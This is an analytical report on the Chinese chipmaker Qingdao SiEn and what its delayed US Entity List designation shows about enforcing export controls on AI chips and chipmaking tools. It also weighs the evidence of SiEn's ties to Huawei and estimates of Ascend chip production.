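# What the Qingdao SiEn case shows about enforcing AI compute export controls

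## What is Qingdao SiEn, and how do US controls reach a Chinese chip factory?

Qingdao SiEn (芯恩, formally SiEn (Qingdao) Integrated Circuits Co.) is a chipmaker in Qingdao, in China's eastern Shandong province. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, named it as part of a covert network of factories serving Huawei, the Chinese technology company that has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added SiEn to the list in December 2024. Later that month Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that SiEn was test-producing 14-nanometre chips, far more advanced than its earlier products, with Huawei's support.

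For the fifteen months between the warning and the listing, SiEn could legally buy many kinds of American chipmaking machinery without a licence. This was partly because of what the company appeared to be and partly because of how the US rules divide up the problem.

### The company

Richard Chang (Zhang Rujing) founded SiEn in April 2018, at about 70. After more than 20 years at Texas Instruments, Chang had set up SMIC, now China's largest chipmaker. Chang left SMIC in 2009 and later started Xinsheng, which makes blank silicon wafers. *芯恩*, a Chinese-language profile, presents SiEn as an attempt to give mainland China an advanced "integrated device manufacturer", a company that both designs and makes chips. All three of Chang's companies are now on the Entity List. SMIC was added in 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added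 Xinsheng and SiEn.

Most of the money came from the city. SMM's *Qingdao state-owned equity semiconductor company Xinen Tupu 8-inch factory CIDM model goal*, an August 2021 report from a Chinese market-data firm, lists two Qingdao development-zone committees and the city-owned Aucma group among the founding partners. By April 2023 an Aucma subsidiary held 57.09% of the shares, according to Li's *Chinese IC company Sien IDM receives new funding in Qingdao City*, which cites a Chinese corporate database. Another 20.24% belonged to a company that appears to be an arm of Qingdao's state-assets commission. If so, the city held about 77% of the firm, which had registered capital of about 10 billion yuan ($1.46 billion). The South China Morning Post's *SMIC founder in timely comeback as his new China fab ramps up* put the commission's stake at 67% in 2021. The figures don't match, but either would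 make the city the controlling owner.

SiEn planned three production lines, according to SMM. The first would use 8-inch wafers for power chips and chips that mix analogue and digital circuits. The second would use 12-inch wafers for logic chips at 40 to 28 nm. (These labels, called nodes, refer to generations of chipmaking; a smaller number means a more advanced process.) The third would make photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, for nodes from 180 nm down to 14 nm. The 8-inch line finished its first batch of power chips in July 2021. JW Insights, a Chinese trade publication, reported that about 90% of them worked and that the 12-inch plant was due to start that August.

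SiEn also advertised an unusual business model, in which chip designers and device makers would invest in the plant alongside the manufacturer. SiEn would pick its customers before building the plant and develop its processes for them. About 50 design firms had reportedly joined by 2021, although one investor told Chinese media that the model was mostly early-stage hype. Even if the investor was right, the model would have made a large designer's involvement in the plant look normal. Huawei was among the companies that reportedly discussed investing.

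By 2023, the products credited to SiEn were ordinary chips that aren't used to train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the trade group's presentation, lists microcontrollers at 28 to 180 nm and power electronics. Microcontrollers are the small processors inside appliances and cars, and power chips switch and regulate electric current.

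According to the same article, Huawei acquired SiEn's factory, which is hard to reconcile with the shareholder records. The trade group suggested that Huawei might be creating and buying plants under other companies' names without disclosing its role. Such a plant is known as a shadow fab. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a shadow fab is one that works for a restricted company without carrying its name or openly belonging to it. DIGITIMES, citing South Korean media, later described a network of seven regionally branded companies with 11 fabs between them, and listed SiEn as the one in Qingdao. The ownership records alone would suggest a municipal industrial project of a kind common in China, but they can't settle whether SiEn is a shadow fab, because a shadow fab is supposed to look like an ordinary project.

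### Why controls on AI chips extend to factories

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of both AI chips and the machines used to make them. If it had restricted only the chips, Chinese firms could still have imported the machines and made their own chips. BIS's follow-up rule on the machines, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), links them to advanced weapons, supercomputers and military AI.

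Chinese companies are already making substitutes for restricted chips. In September 2025, Huawei announced a three-year series of AI chips to fill the gap left by Nvidia, which cannot sell its best products in China, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). SMIC makes Huawei's latest Ascend AI accelerators on an enhanced 7 nm process. According to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, it does this without the most advanced lithography machines.

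SMIC and its peers still depend on foreign equipment. Five companies supply an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, obtained sales data from all five. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

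US rules target only the part of that trade that supports "advanced-node" chips. For logic, the category that includes AI processors, this means roughly 16/14 nm or below. For memory, it means 128 layers or more for flash storage and roughly 18 nm or below for DRAM, the working memory that manufacturers use to build the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators. SiEn's 28 nm microcontrollers were one generation too old to count as advanced-node.

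### Three layers of control

**Country-wide controls** cover the widest area of any layer but the narrowest range of products. They require a licence for an item going to any buyer in China, and they apply to a little over three dozen types of tool that only advanced production needs, such as equipment for depositing the metal ruthenium under specified conditions. The exporter has to know its own machine and the country of destination, but nothing about the customer.

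This makes the controls easy to apply, but they miss any machine that serves both old and new nodes. For example, in late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's better immersion lithography scanners for all of China. An older model, the NXT:1980i, stayed available to most Chinese buyers even though it can make 7 nm chips. The committee found that Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

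An **end-use control**, in section 744.23 of the export regulations, is meant to cover items that the country-wide list leaves out. An exporter needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even screws and tubing, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. BIS treats each building as a separate facility. Exporters could therefore supply a company's 28 nm building without this licence, even if the company makes 14 nm chips in the building next door.

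Here the exporter has to know what somebody else's factory makes, which is much harder. To stop exporters from simply not finding out, BIS also requires a licence when the exporter knows that a chipmaking tool is going to a Chinese fab but does not know whether the fab makes advanced-node chips. BIS confirmed this in its 2023 rule, in response to a company's question, and extended it to chips the plant "will" make as well as those it already makes. A signed statement from the buyer is good practice but does not settle the question. The exporter must weigh everything it learns in the normal course of business, and deliberately avoiding information is itself a violation.

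Suppliers objected that many of them could not distinguish between fabs, especially when selling through several layers of distributors. BIS acknowledged the compliance challenge but kept the rule, arguing that it would affect Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities less than secretive ones. That makes some sense, but it also gives a fab that wants to make advanced chips a good reason to present itself convincingly as a maker of older ones.

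The **Entity List** makes the government responsible for identifying organisations of concern, so exporters only have to check whether BIS has named an organisation. To list one, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The government does not need to prove or even allege a past offence. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote, but must agree unanimously to remove or change an entry.

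All three layers apply to items under US jurisdiction, which in practice have mostly been American-made tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron answer mainly to their own governments. The Netherlands and Japan have country-wide controls similar to the American ones, but neither has matched the US restrictions on named companies.

### One etching tool, three buyers

Suppose a US company makes an etching tool, a machine that carves circuit patterns into a wafer. The tool works at both 28 nm and 7 nm, and its specifications keep it off the country-wide list. The industry calls such equipment "node-agnostic". It exists partly because fabs can make smaller features with machines intended for larger ones, using techniques such as double patterning, which builds up a fine pattern in more than one pass.

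Three Chinese fabs want to buy it.

**(a) If the fab is on the Entity List**, the exporter needs a licence whatever the fab makes. BIS can still grant one, because each entry has its own licensing policy. Under SMIC's 2020 entry, BIS presumed denial only for equipment uniquely required at 10 nm and below, and reviewed other tools case by case. From 2021 to 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned.

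**(b) The fab is unlisted, but the exporter knows it makes 7 nm chips.** The end-use control still applies, and BIS reviews applications from Chinese-owned fabs with a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse. An unlisted fab can thus face a harsher policy than a listed one. For example, CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was not on the Entity List when the House committee reported, yet US suppliers faced restrictions on selling to it because of what it produces.

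**(c) An unlisted fab that says it makes 28 nm chips.** Neither the tool nor the fab's name triggers a licence requirement, so whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about the fab. The fab's word is not enough. But if the order, the product catalogue and the exporter's own engineers on site all indicate 28 nm production, with no sign of a later move to finer chips, the exporter can reasonably conclude that this is not an advanced-node facility and ship the tool without a licence. BIS then has no application to review. If the exporter can't reach that conclusion, it needs a licence.

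Moving the tool later to a 7 nm fab inside China would also require a licence. When a commenter doubted that the US government could police such transfers, BIS pointed to the toolmakers' staff, who typically work on site to help run the equipment. This offers some protection, but it relies on the seller to notice and report what its customer does.

In August 2023 SiEn was in position (c). It was not on the Entity List, and the end-use control, in force since October 2022, did not apply to a plant known for making chips at 28 nm and above. The planned mask line down to 14 nm might have made a careful exporter hesitate, but making masks for a node is very different from making chips at it. SiEn was among the 30 largest customers in China of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

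The trade group's warning did little to change this legal position, because it concerned the customer behind SiEn, while the end-use control depends on the chips a building makes. Huawei's place on the Entity List matters when Huawei is a party to the transaction, but if a plant buys in its own name, the paperwork doesn't name Huawei. The product range reported with the warning, if anything, supported the view that SiEn was a mature-node fab.

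BIS had a quicker option than listing. Section 744.23 also lets it notify individual exporters that they need a licence to sell to a particular buyer, if it sees an unacceptable risk of advanced-node use or diversion. SiEn's access was already limited before December 2024. In 2023 and 2024, ASML filed several US licence applications that named SiEn among the end users, and BIS had approved none of those the House Select Committee examined. The committee does not explain why these items needed a licence. BIS may have issued such a notice, or the items may have been on the country-wide list.

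## How closely is SiEn tied to Huawei and its Ascend AI chips?

Huawei has probably given SiEn substantial technical help. The evidence that Huawei owns or controls the company is much weaker, and there appears to be no public report of SiEn making an Ascend chip. Many of the published claims trace back to the same few unnamed sources, so the evidence can look stronger than it is.

### The evidence of a Huawei link

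The oldest claim dates from January 2021, when one unnamed source told Nikkei that Huawei was in talks to invest in SiEn, with support from the Qingdao government. KrASIA republished the article as *Huawei ramps up chip investment in fight for survival*. Huawei declined to comment and SiEn did not respond. The talks were plausible because Huawei's venture capital arm had by then invested in at least 25 Chinese technology companies, taking stakes of 3% to 15%. But there is no sign that the deal went through, and the shareholders named in later records are mostly city government entities.

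The House Select Committee on the CCP later wrote that Huawei had "at least serious discussions about investing directly in SiEn". It cites only the 2021 Nikkei article and words the claim more firmly than Nikkei did. The committee also called Huawei "inextricably linked" with the operations of SiEn and similar firms. For that claim, it cites a Financial Times article, a Bloomberg article and two posts on Baidu's public forums. One post asks whether SwaySure, a Shenzhen memory maker, is related to Huawei, and the other is about a memory patent.

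The trade group's 2023 presentation is harder to assess. The public learned of it secondhand, through Bloomberg, and its claim that Huawei had acquired SiEn's factory conflicts with the ownership records. A US industry association could plausibly learn a lot from members that do business in China, but some of those members also compete with Chinese chipmakers. Without knowing what the group relied on, it's hard to give its warning much weight on its own.

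In an October 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) named SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu as apparent members of Huawei's network, citing Bloomberg's article on the trade group's warning. They had more evidence for the two Shenzhen companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Both ultimately belong to a Shenzhen state investment group that also controls PXW, a chipmaker that BIS had already listed over the risk that it would pass goods to another listed company. Former Huawei executives also ran SwaySure. The committee's leaders argued that PXW's sister companies must pose the same risk. That argument doesn't extend to SiEn, which belongs to a different city, and the letter gives no details of SiEn's ownership.

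The best evidence is Nikkei Asia's December 2024 reporting that a special Huawei task force had supported SiEn for two years. During that time, SiEn had built two additional plants and begun test production at 14 nm, with 7 nm as its next goal. Industry managers also described how such task forces work. Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC (the world's largest contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan), Intel and Applied Materials. It sent them to its production partners across China, where they sat in on technical meetings and helped solve production problems.

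Nikkei's task-force account is specific, and it would explain how a maker of 28 nm microcontrollers came to be testing a far harder process. But the sources were again unnamed, and neither SiEn nor Huawei answered Nikkei's questions. Sending engineers also doesn't show that Huawei controls SiEn. Huawei sent a similar team to SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company, and a customer with few alternative suppliers has good reason to improve the ones it has. A separate Nikkei article, republished as KrASIA's *Huawei building vast chip equipment R&D center in Shanghai*, lists Qingdao among the cities where Huawei was entering chip production with partners backed by local governments. This fits the task-force account but comes from the same news organisation.

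BIS listed SiEn because it found a significant risk that the company would contribute to Huawei's chipmaking. Officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, so the listing adds some evidence to the press reports. But a finding of risk doesn't show that Huawei already directs the plant.

The boldest claims about SiEn's ties to Huawei and its capabilities have the weakest support. In *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (May 2025), Tsai and Li relayed South Korean reports that SiEn had five fabs and was among the companies with sites capable of "sub-7nm" production. But SiEn had only been testing 14 nm chips five months earlier, and even SMIC was still working at 7 nm. The fab counts are also inconsistent, since the article credits SiEn and three other companies with 12 fabs, while the whole network supposedly has 11. One unnamed insider said that people in the industry recognised all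 the companies in the network as Huawei's.

Huawei denies the network exists, according to ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). The denial is compatible with Nikkei's account, since Huawei could send engineers to SiEn without owning any of it.

### What SiEn can make

Moving from 28 nm to 14 nm involves changing the transistor's design as well as its size. At around 16/14 nm, chipmakers switched from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which current flows through a thin raised fin. A building where 14 nm chips are made also falls under the end-use control, whether or not Huawei is involved.

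But Ascend chips need a 7 nm-class process, so a 14 nm one isn't enough. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, known as N+3. They measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than on a comparable TSMC process. To reach that density without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC appears to form its finest wiring by quadruple patterning, which turns one printed pattern into lines four times as dense. This adds steps and cost, and leaves less room for error.

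SiEn would have to develop such a process or obtain one. SMIC is already licensing its technology to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction, so SiEn might not need to develop the process from scratch. There is no public sign that SiEn has a licence.

Reports since the listing suggest that Ascend chips are made elsewhere. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), which summarises Financial Times reporting, places Huawei's own line for Ascend and smartphone chips in Shenzhen and lists SiEn among the suppliers of power chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported plans for three fabs dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, the first due to start by the end of that year. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), it was unclear who owned them, and Huawei denied planning a fab of its own. TrendForce's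 *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarises a Nikkei report on preparations for advanced production, and the Huawei-linked companies it mentions are in southern China, far from Qingdao.

None of this rules out secret production at SiEn, but no one has publicly confirmed that its 14 nm line has moved beyond testing or that the company has produced anything at 7 nm.

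### Where Ascend chips come from

An Ascend accelerator combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with memory that supplies them with data. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies.

Huawei designs the logic dies and has had two main sources for them. One is SMIC, which has struggled with low yields, meaning many of the dies on each wafer don't work. The other was TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei without a licence. The research group Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around the rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the total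 from TSMC at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. They concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies.

Most of the memory was foreign too. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the US announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

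### Why the 2025 estimates differ

Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 vary by a factor of four, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government, June 2025 | No more than 200,000 | Chips that Huawei was "indigenously manufacturing" |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 400,000 | 300,000 of the older 910B and 100,000 of the 910C |
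| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends, with dies from both SMIC and TSMC; 653,000 are 910Cs |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | All Ascends |

The word "indigenously" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's account of the government figure may explain much of the gap. If officials left out chips with TSMC dies, the lowest and highest estimates could both be roughly right. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei's 2025 output needed about 1.5 million logic dies, at two per 910C and one per 910B. The 507,000 chips they estimate for 2024 were mostly 910Bs and needed a little over half a million more dies. The 2.9 million TSMC dies could in principle have covered both years, even with some losses in assembly.

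Patel and colleagues don't accept that reconciliation. They consider the 200,000 figure far too low because SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. They also expected SMIC to make far more dies in 2025 than Huawei had the memory to use. But their argument is about what SMIC could produce, and its actual output of working dies is not public. Epoch's similar total isn't a fully independent check, because its model uses SemiAnalysis for some of its memory estimates.

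### Memory as the bottleneck

A 910C uses eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Ignoring losses in assembly, the number of finished chips is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

- logic dies ÷ 2
- HBM stacks ÷ 8

Suppose Huawei has a million logic dies and two million HBM stacks. That is enough logic for 500,000 chips but only enough memory to finish 250,000. If SiEn supplied another 200,000 perfect logic dies, Huawei still could not finish more chips and would have more unused dies.

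Patel and colleagues expected the memory maker CXMT to produce two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. They forecast that without more foreign HBM, Huawei's output would fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs. With enough memory for every logic die, they thought it could exceed five million. On those numbers, the supply of memory would limit Huawei's output far more than the supply of logic dies.

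Their estimate of SMIC's capacity may be too high. They assumed 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, while Nikkei's sources put China's output at under 20,000 in early 2026. But even at 20,000 a month, SMIC would need no more than about a fifth of its advanced capacity to make a million dies, twice as many as domestic memory could supply.

Huawei's output in 2026 nevertheless looks likely to rise. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, close to the figure that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei was expecting to ship:

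- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Its figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Patel and colleagues' forecast, so the two mainly differ over how many chips Huawei could make with other memory. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei, however, built the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which depends more on computing power than on memory speed.

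This weakens the case that another logic fab would add nothing. Half of the chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate aren't limited by HBM supply. If Huawei made many more of these, it could run short of logic capacity sooner. But they are less versatile, and Epoch found no sign in Huawei's published plans through 2029 that it intends to keep making chips without HBM. All 1.5 million chips together would provide less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

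### When SiEn would start to matter

SiEn could add to Ascend output directly once memory is less scarce. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis estimates in which CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other suppliers may follow. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a planned plant in Shenzhen involving Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government. If these projects succeed, logic dies could become scarce towards the end of the decade, especially if Huawei also puts more logic in each chip.

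By then SiEn would need a 7 nm process with few enough defects to make large dies. The chance that a die contains a defect rises steeply with its area. Epoch calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded for this reason that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies, from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. As a newcomer, SiEn would probably start with more defects than SMIC and so get fewer working dies from each wafer.

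SiEn could also help without making Ascend chips, by taking over other work from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei-run fabs to free SMIC's lines for other customers, such as the AI chip designer Cambricon. SMIC gives much of its advanced capacity to phone processors, whose small dies are more profitable. It would have more capacity for AI chips if SiEn could make those processors, but Huawei's latest ones also need a 7 nm-class process. A 14 nm line at SiEn could therefore take over only older and simpler products. Cambricon and other Chinese designers are also competing with Huawei for the same domestic HBM, so extra capacity at SMIC would yield few additional accelerators until the memory supply grows.

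## Why was SiEn listed fifteen months after the first public warning, and what did the delay cost?

BIS listed SiEn with 139 other organisations in a package that took months to negotiate within the US government and with Japan and the Netherlands. Those negotiations probably explain most of the delay, although BIS could have listed SiEn separately. In the meantime, US toolmakers sold billions of dollars of equipment to Chinese firms linked to Huawei. How much of it went to SiEn isn't public.

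### From warning to listing

BIS had moved much faster in a similar case. On 5 October 2022, Bloomberg reported that PXW, the Shenzhen chipmaker, might help Huawei get around US sanctions. BIS published its decision to list PXW 75 days later, on 19 December, whereas SiEn's listing took more than six times as long. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP later praised BIS for acting "quickly and correctly" in the PXW case.

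| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2023 | News outlets report the trade group's warning | 0 |
| 3 October 2023 | Bloomberg reports that Taiwanese companies are helping Huawei with its chip plants | 41 |
| March 2024 | Bloomberg reports that US officials are considering listing SiEn | about 200 |
| 16 October 2024 | The committee's leaders ask the Commerce Department to act | 420 |
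| 2 December 2024 | BIS lists SiEn | 467 |

The first public warning may have come before the August reports. Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* says the trade group told Bloomberg that several media outlets had reported the same developments months before its presentation. In July 2023 the group had itself urged the government to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted industry more extensively. BIS responded to the August reports by saying it was continually reviewing its controls and would not hesitate to act.

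By March 2024, the administration was considering blacklisting the chipmakers SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Air Freight News as *US weighs sanctioning Huawei's secretive Chinese chip network*. Officials therefore knew about SiEn for at least the last eight months of the delay.

The committee's October letter probably had little effect on the decision, since officials had been considering it for months. The Commerce Department said only that it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to the South China Morning Post's *Key lawmakers push to cut off Huawei suppliers from US chip gear*.

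### Why it took so long

The best-documented cause of the delay is negotiation with allies. The administration held the package back for months while it tried to win foreign partners' support and address industry concerns, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). US officials worried that without allied support, Chinese fabs would replace American tools with Dutch and Japanese ones. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also pointed to the complexity of the rules and the number of US agencies involved.

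The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't need allied agreement to list SiEn. It had listed PXW before Japan or the Netherlands introduced broad controls on chipmaking tools. It could have listed SiEn in 2023 and extended the restrictions to foreign-made tools later, as it did in December 2024 for seven organisations that were already on the list.

There was a reasonable argument for waiting. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, SemiAnalysis, 2024) calls it a "lose-lose outcome" when the US alone restricts a tool that a foreign competitor also makes, because the American company loses the sale and the Chinese fab still gets its machine. The talks with allies did produce some results, including limits on their shipments of specialised parts containing US technology. But the final rule still exempted most Japanese and Dutch exports, and closing that gap had been the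 main reason to wait.

Relations with Beijing may also have delayed the listing. Bloomberg's sources expected the timing to depend on them, at a time when the two governments were discussing a call between their presidents and another visit to China by the US Treasury Secretary. There seems to be no later account of whether diplomacy actually caused a delay.

Two other explanations are plausible but rest on inference. Officials may have needed more evidence. The legal bar for a listing is low, but the public case against SiEn was thin, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the Commerce Department had evidence beyond what the press had reported. Listing SiEn may also have seemed less urgent because it made older-generation products. Those products help explain why so many sales needed no licence, but no official has publicly cited them as a reason for the delay.

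SwaySure's listing counts against both explanations. Its public ties to Huawei were stronger than SiEn's, and it was reportedly developing advanced memory for AI. If weak evidence or mature products had been the main obstacle, BIS would presumably have listed SwaySure well before SiEn, but it listed them on the same day.

Industry lobbying is well documented, but its effect on the listing date is not. In spring 2024, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research argued against cutting off three Chinese firms that the government had linked to Huawei. The equipment makers said they had already earned $6 billion from the three and planned to sell them billions more, Swanson reported in the New York Times article *How U.S. Firms Battled a Government Crackdown to Keep Tech Sales*. Swanson doesn't name the Chinese firms, but they were probably SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, the three Huawei-linked chipmakers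 that Bloomberg had named in March.

The government rejected the toolmakers' request. Two officials told the Washington Post that the Commerce Department had been receptive to industry's case for looser controls on Huawei's fabs, but that the White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments had pushed back. A third official said lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus". Even an unsuccessful campaign can use up months if agencies disagree about it, so lobbying may well have contributed to the delay, though we can only guess how much.

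### What the toolmakers sold in the meantime

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, SiEn was one of eight companies that were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. PXW, which BIS had listed in December 2022, was a top-30 customer of only ASML and Tokyo Electron. PXW is probably the best available clue to what an earlier listing of SiEn would have done. American sales to SiEn would have shrunk sharply, while Dutch and Japanese sales could have continued.

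Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, with over half going to US companies. That was 27% more than in 2023, which implies about $5.7 billion for 2023. If the network spread its spending evenly over each year, it bought roughly $8.7 billion of foreign tools between the warning and the listing, including more than $4 billion from US companies. SiEn's share must be smaller, since these figures cover the whole network. The figures also rely on a forecast for the end of 2024.

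Lam Research's sales show the shift towards firms that the US had not yet restricted. The committee totalled Lam's sales to customers that were already on a US restricted list at the time of sale, then its sales to all customers on such a list by February 2025, including sales made before the customer was listed. The difference between the two totals is sales to firms that the US restricted only afterwards.

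| Share of Lam's China revenue | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers restricted by February 2025 | 39% | 59% |
| Customers already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Difference: customers restricted only later | 10% | 52% |

In dollars, the broader count rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024. Those amounts imply total China revenue of about $4.4 billion and $6.3 billion, so sales to firms restricted only later rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

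The committee suggested that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted customers to others that took their place. On an earnings call that Patel and colleagues quote, Lam's chief financial officer described a less deliberate shift, saying that the company's Chinese customer for flash-memory tools, perhaps its largest customer, "went away in '23" after the US restrictions, and that the growth into 2024 came from a different mix of business. Some toolmakers also told the committee that they had shipped delayed orders to China when orders from elsewhere slowed.

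US rules left Tokyo Electron free to keep selling most of its tools to restricted firms, yet the share of its China revenue from firms that were restricted only later rose from 22.6% to 30%. New Chinese fabs were therefore probably buying more equipment whatever the US did. But Lam's share rose by 42 percentage points, compared with about seven for Tokyo Electron, which suggests that the restrictions did change who Lam sold to. The comparison is crude because the two companies sell different ranges of tools and have different financial years.

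There are several reasons not to treat the 52% as a measure of sales to SiEn, or even to Huawei's network:

- **It includes firms on lists that don't restrict exports.** The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. CXMT, the memory maker, joined the Defense Department's list in January 2025, so any earlier sales to it by Lam would fall within the 52%. The committee gives no figure for these sales. CXMT can be a very large customer, however: Patel and colleagues put Applied Materials' earnings from it at over $3 billion, without giving a period. If Lam had sold CXMT $1 billion of tools in fiscal 2024, that alone would be almost a third of the $3.3 billion.
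- **The dates don't match the delay.** Lam's fiscal 2024 ran from about July 2023 to June 2024. It began before the warning and ended five months before the listing.
- **The committee's own account is inconsistent in one place.** A footnote describes the trends in US sales under the two counts differently from the main text. The dollar amounts for Lam fit the main text.

The committee also did not look for violations or accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. Export violations in this industry do come to light, though. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations that it had re-exported controlled tools without permission to SMIC, a Chinese firm on the Entity List, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). SiEn was not on that list until December 2024.

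### The terms of the listing

Exporters now need a licence to send SiEn anything under US jurisdiction, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to every application. For SwaySure and Pengxinxu, BIS presumes denial only for specified advanced tools and many node-agnostic ones, and considers other items case by case.

It is odd that SiEn got stricter terms than the other two companies, because it had the weakest public ties to Huawei. BIS gave no reason for the difference. Officials may have been more worried about SiEn's move towards 14 nm logic chips, or may have had unpublished information about the company. Two days after the listing, John Moolenaar (2024), chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed SiEn's terms but objected to the other two companies' exceptions. He told the Commerce Department that the exceptions had no national security justification and seemed to support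 press reports of industry influence.

BIS also gave all three firms a Footnote 5 designation, which it applied to only nine of the 140 new entries. The designation extends the licence requirement to certain types of foreign-made chipmaking tools, even if the only American technology involved was used to make a single chip inside the tool. Almost any modern tool contains chips, so the rule can in principle reach nearly all foreign-made tools of those types.

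The Footnote 5 mark also matters for American companies, because they make many of their tools abroad. Patel and colleagues described an etching chamber that Lam could not ship to China from its US factories. Before the new rule, Lam could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, as long as no US persons took part. Footnote 5 blocked much of this trade with SiEn and the other marked firms. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply with this part of the rule.

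However, the rule exempts tools made in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Columbian reported that the administration had considered applying US controls directly to Tokyo Electron and ASML but dropped the idea after months of talks. ASML said it expected no direct material impact on its 2024 business, and shares in the American toolmakers rose on the day of the announcement.

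### What changed afterwards

The listing barred US companies from almost all sales to SiEn unless BIS makes an exception. It changed much less for ASML and Tokyo Electron. In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to firms that were restricted at the time. Tokyo Electron sold those firms $1.23 billion of equipment, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. The committee thought it unlikely that the two foreign companies would stop selling to SiEn just because the US had listed it.

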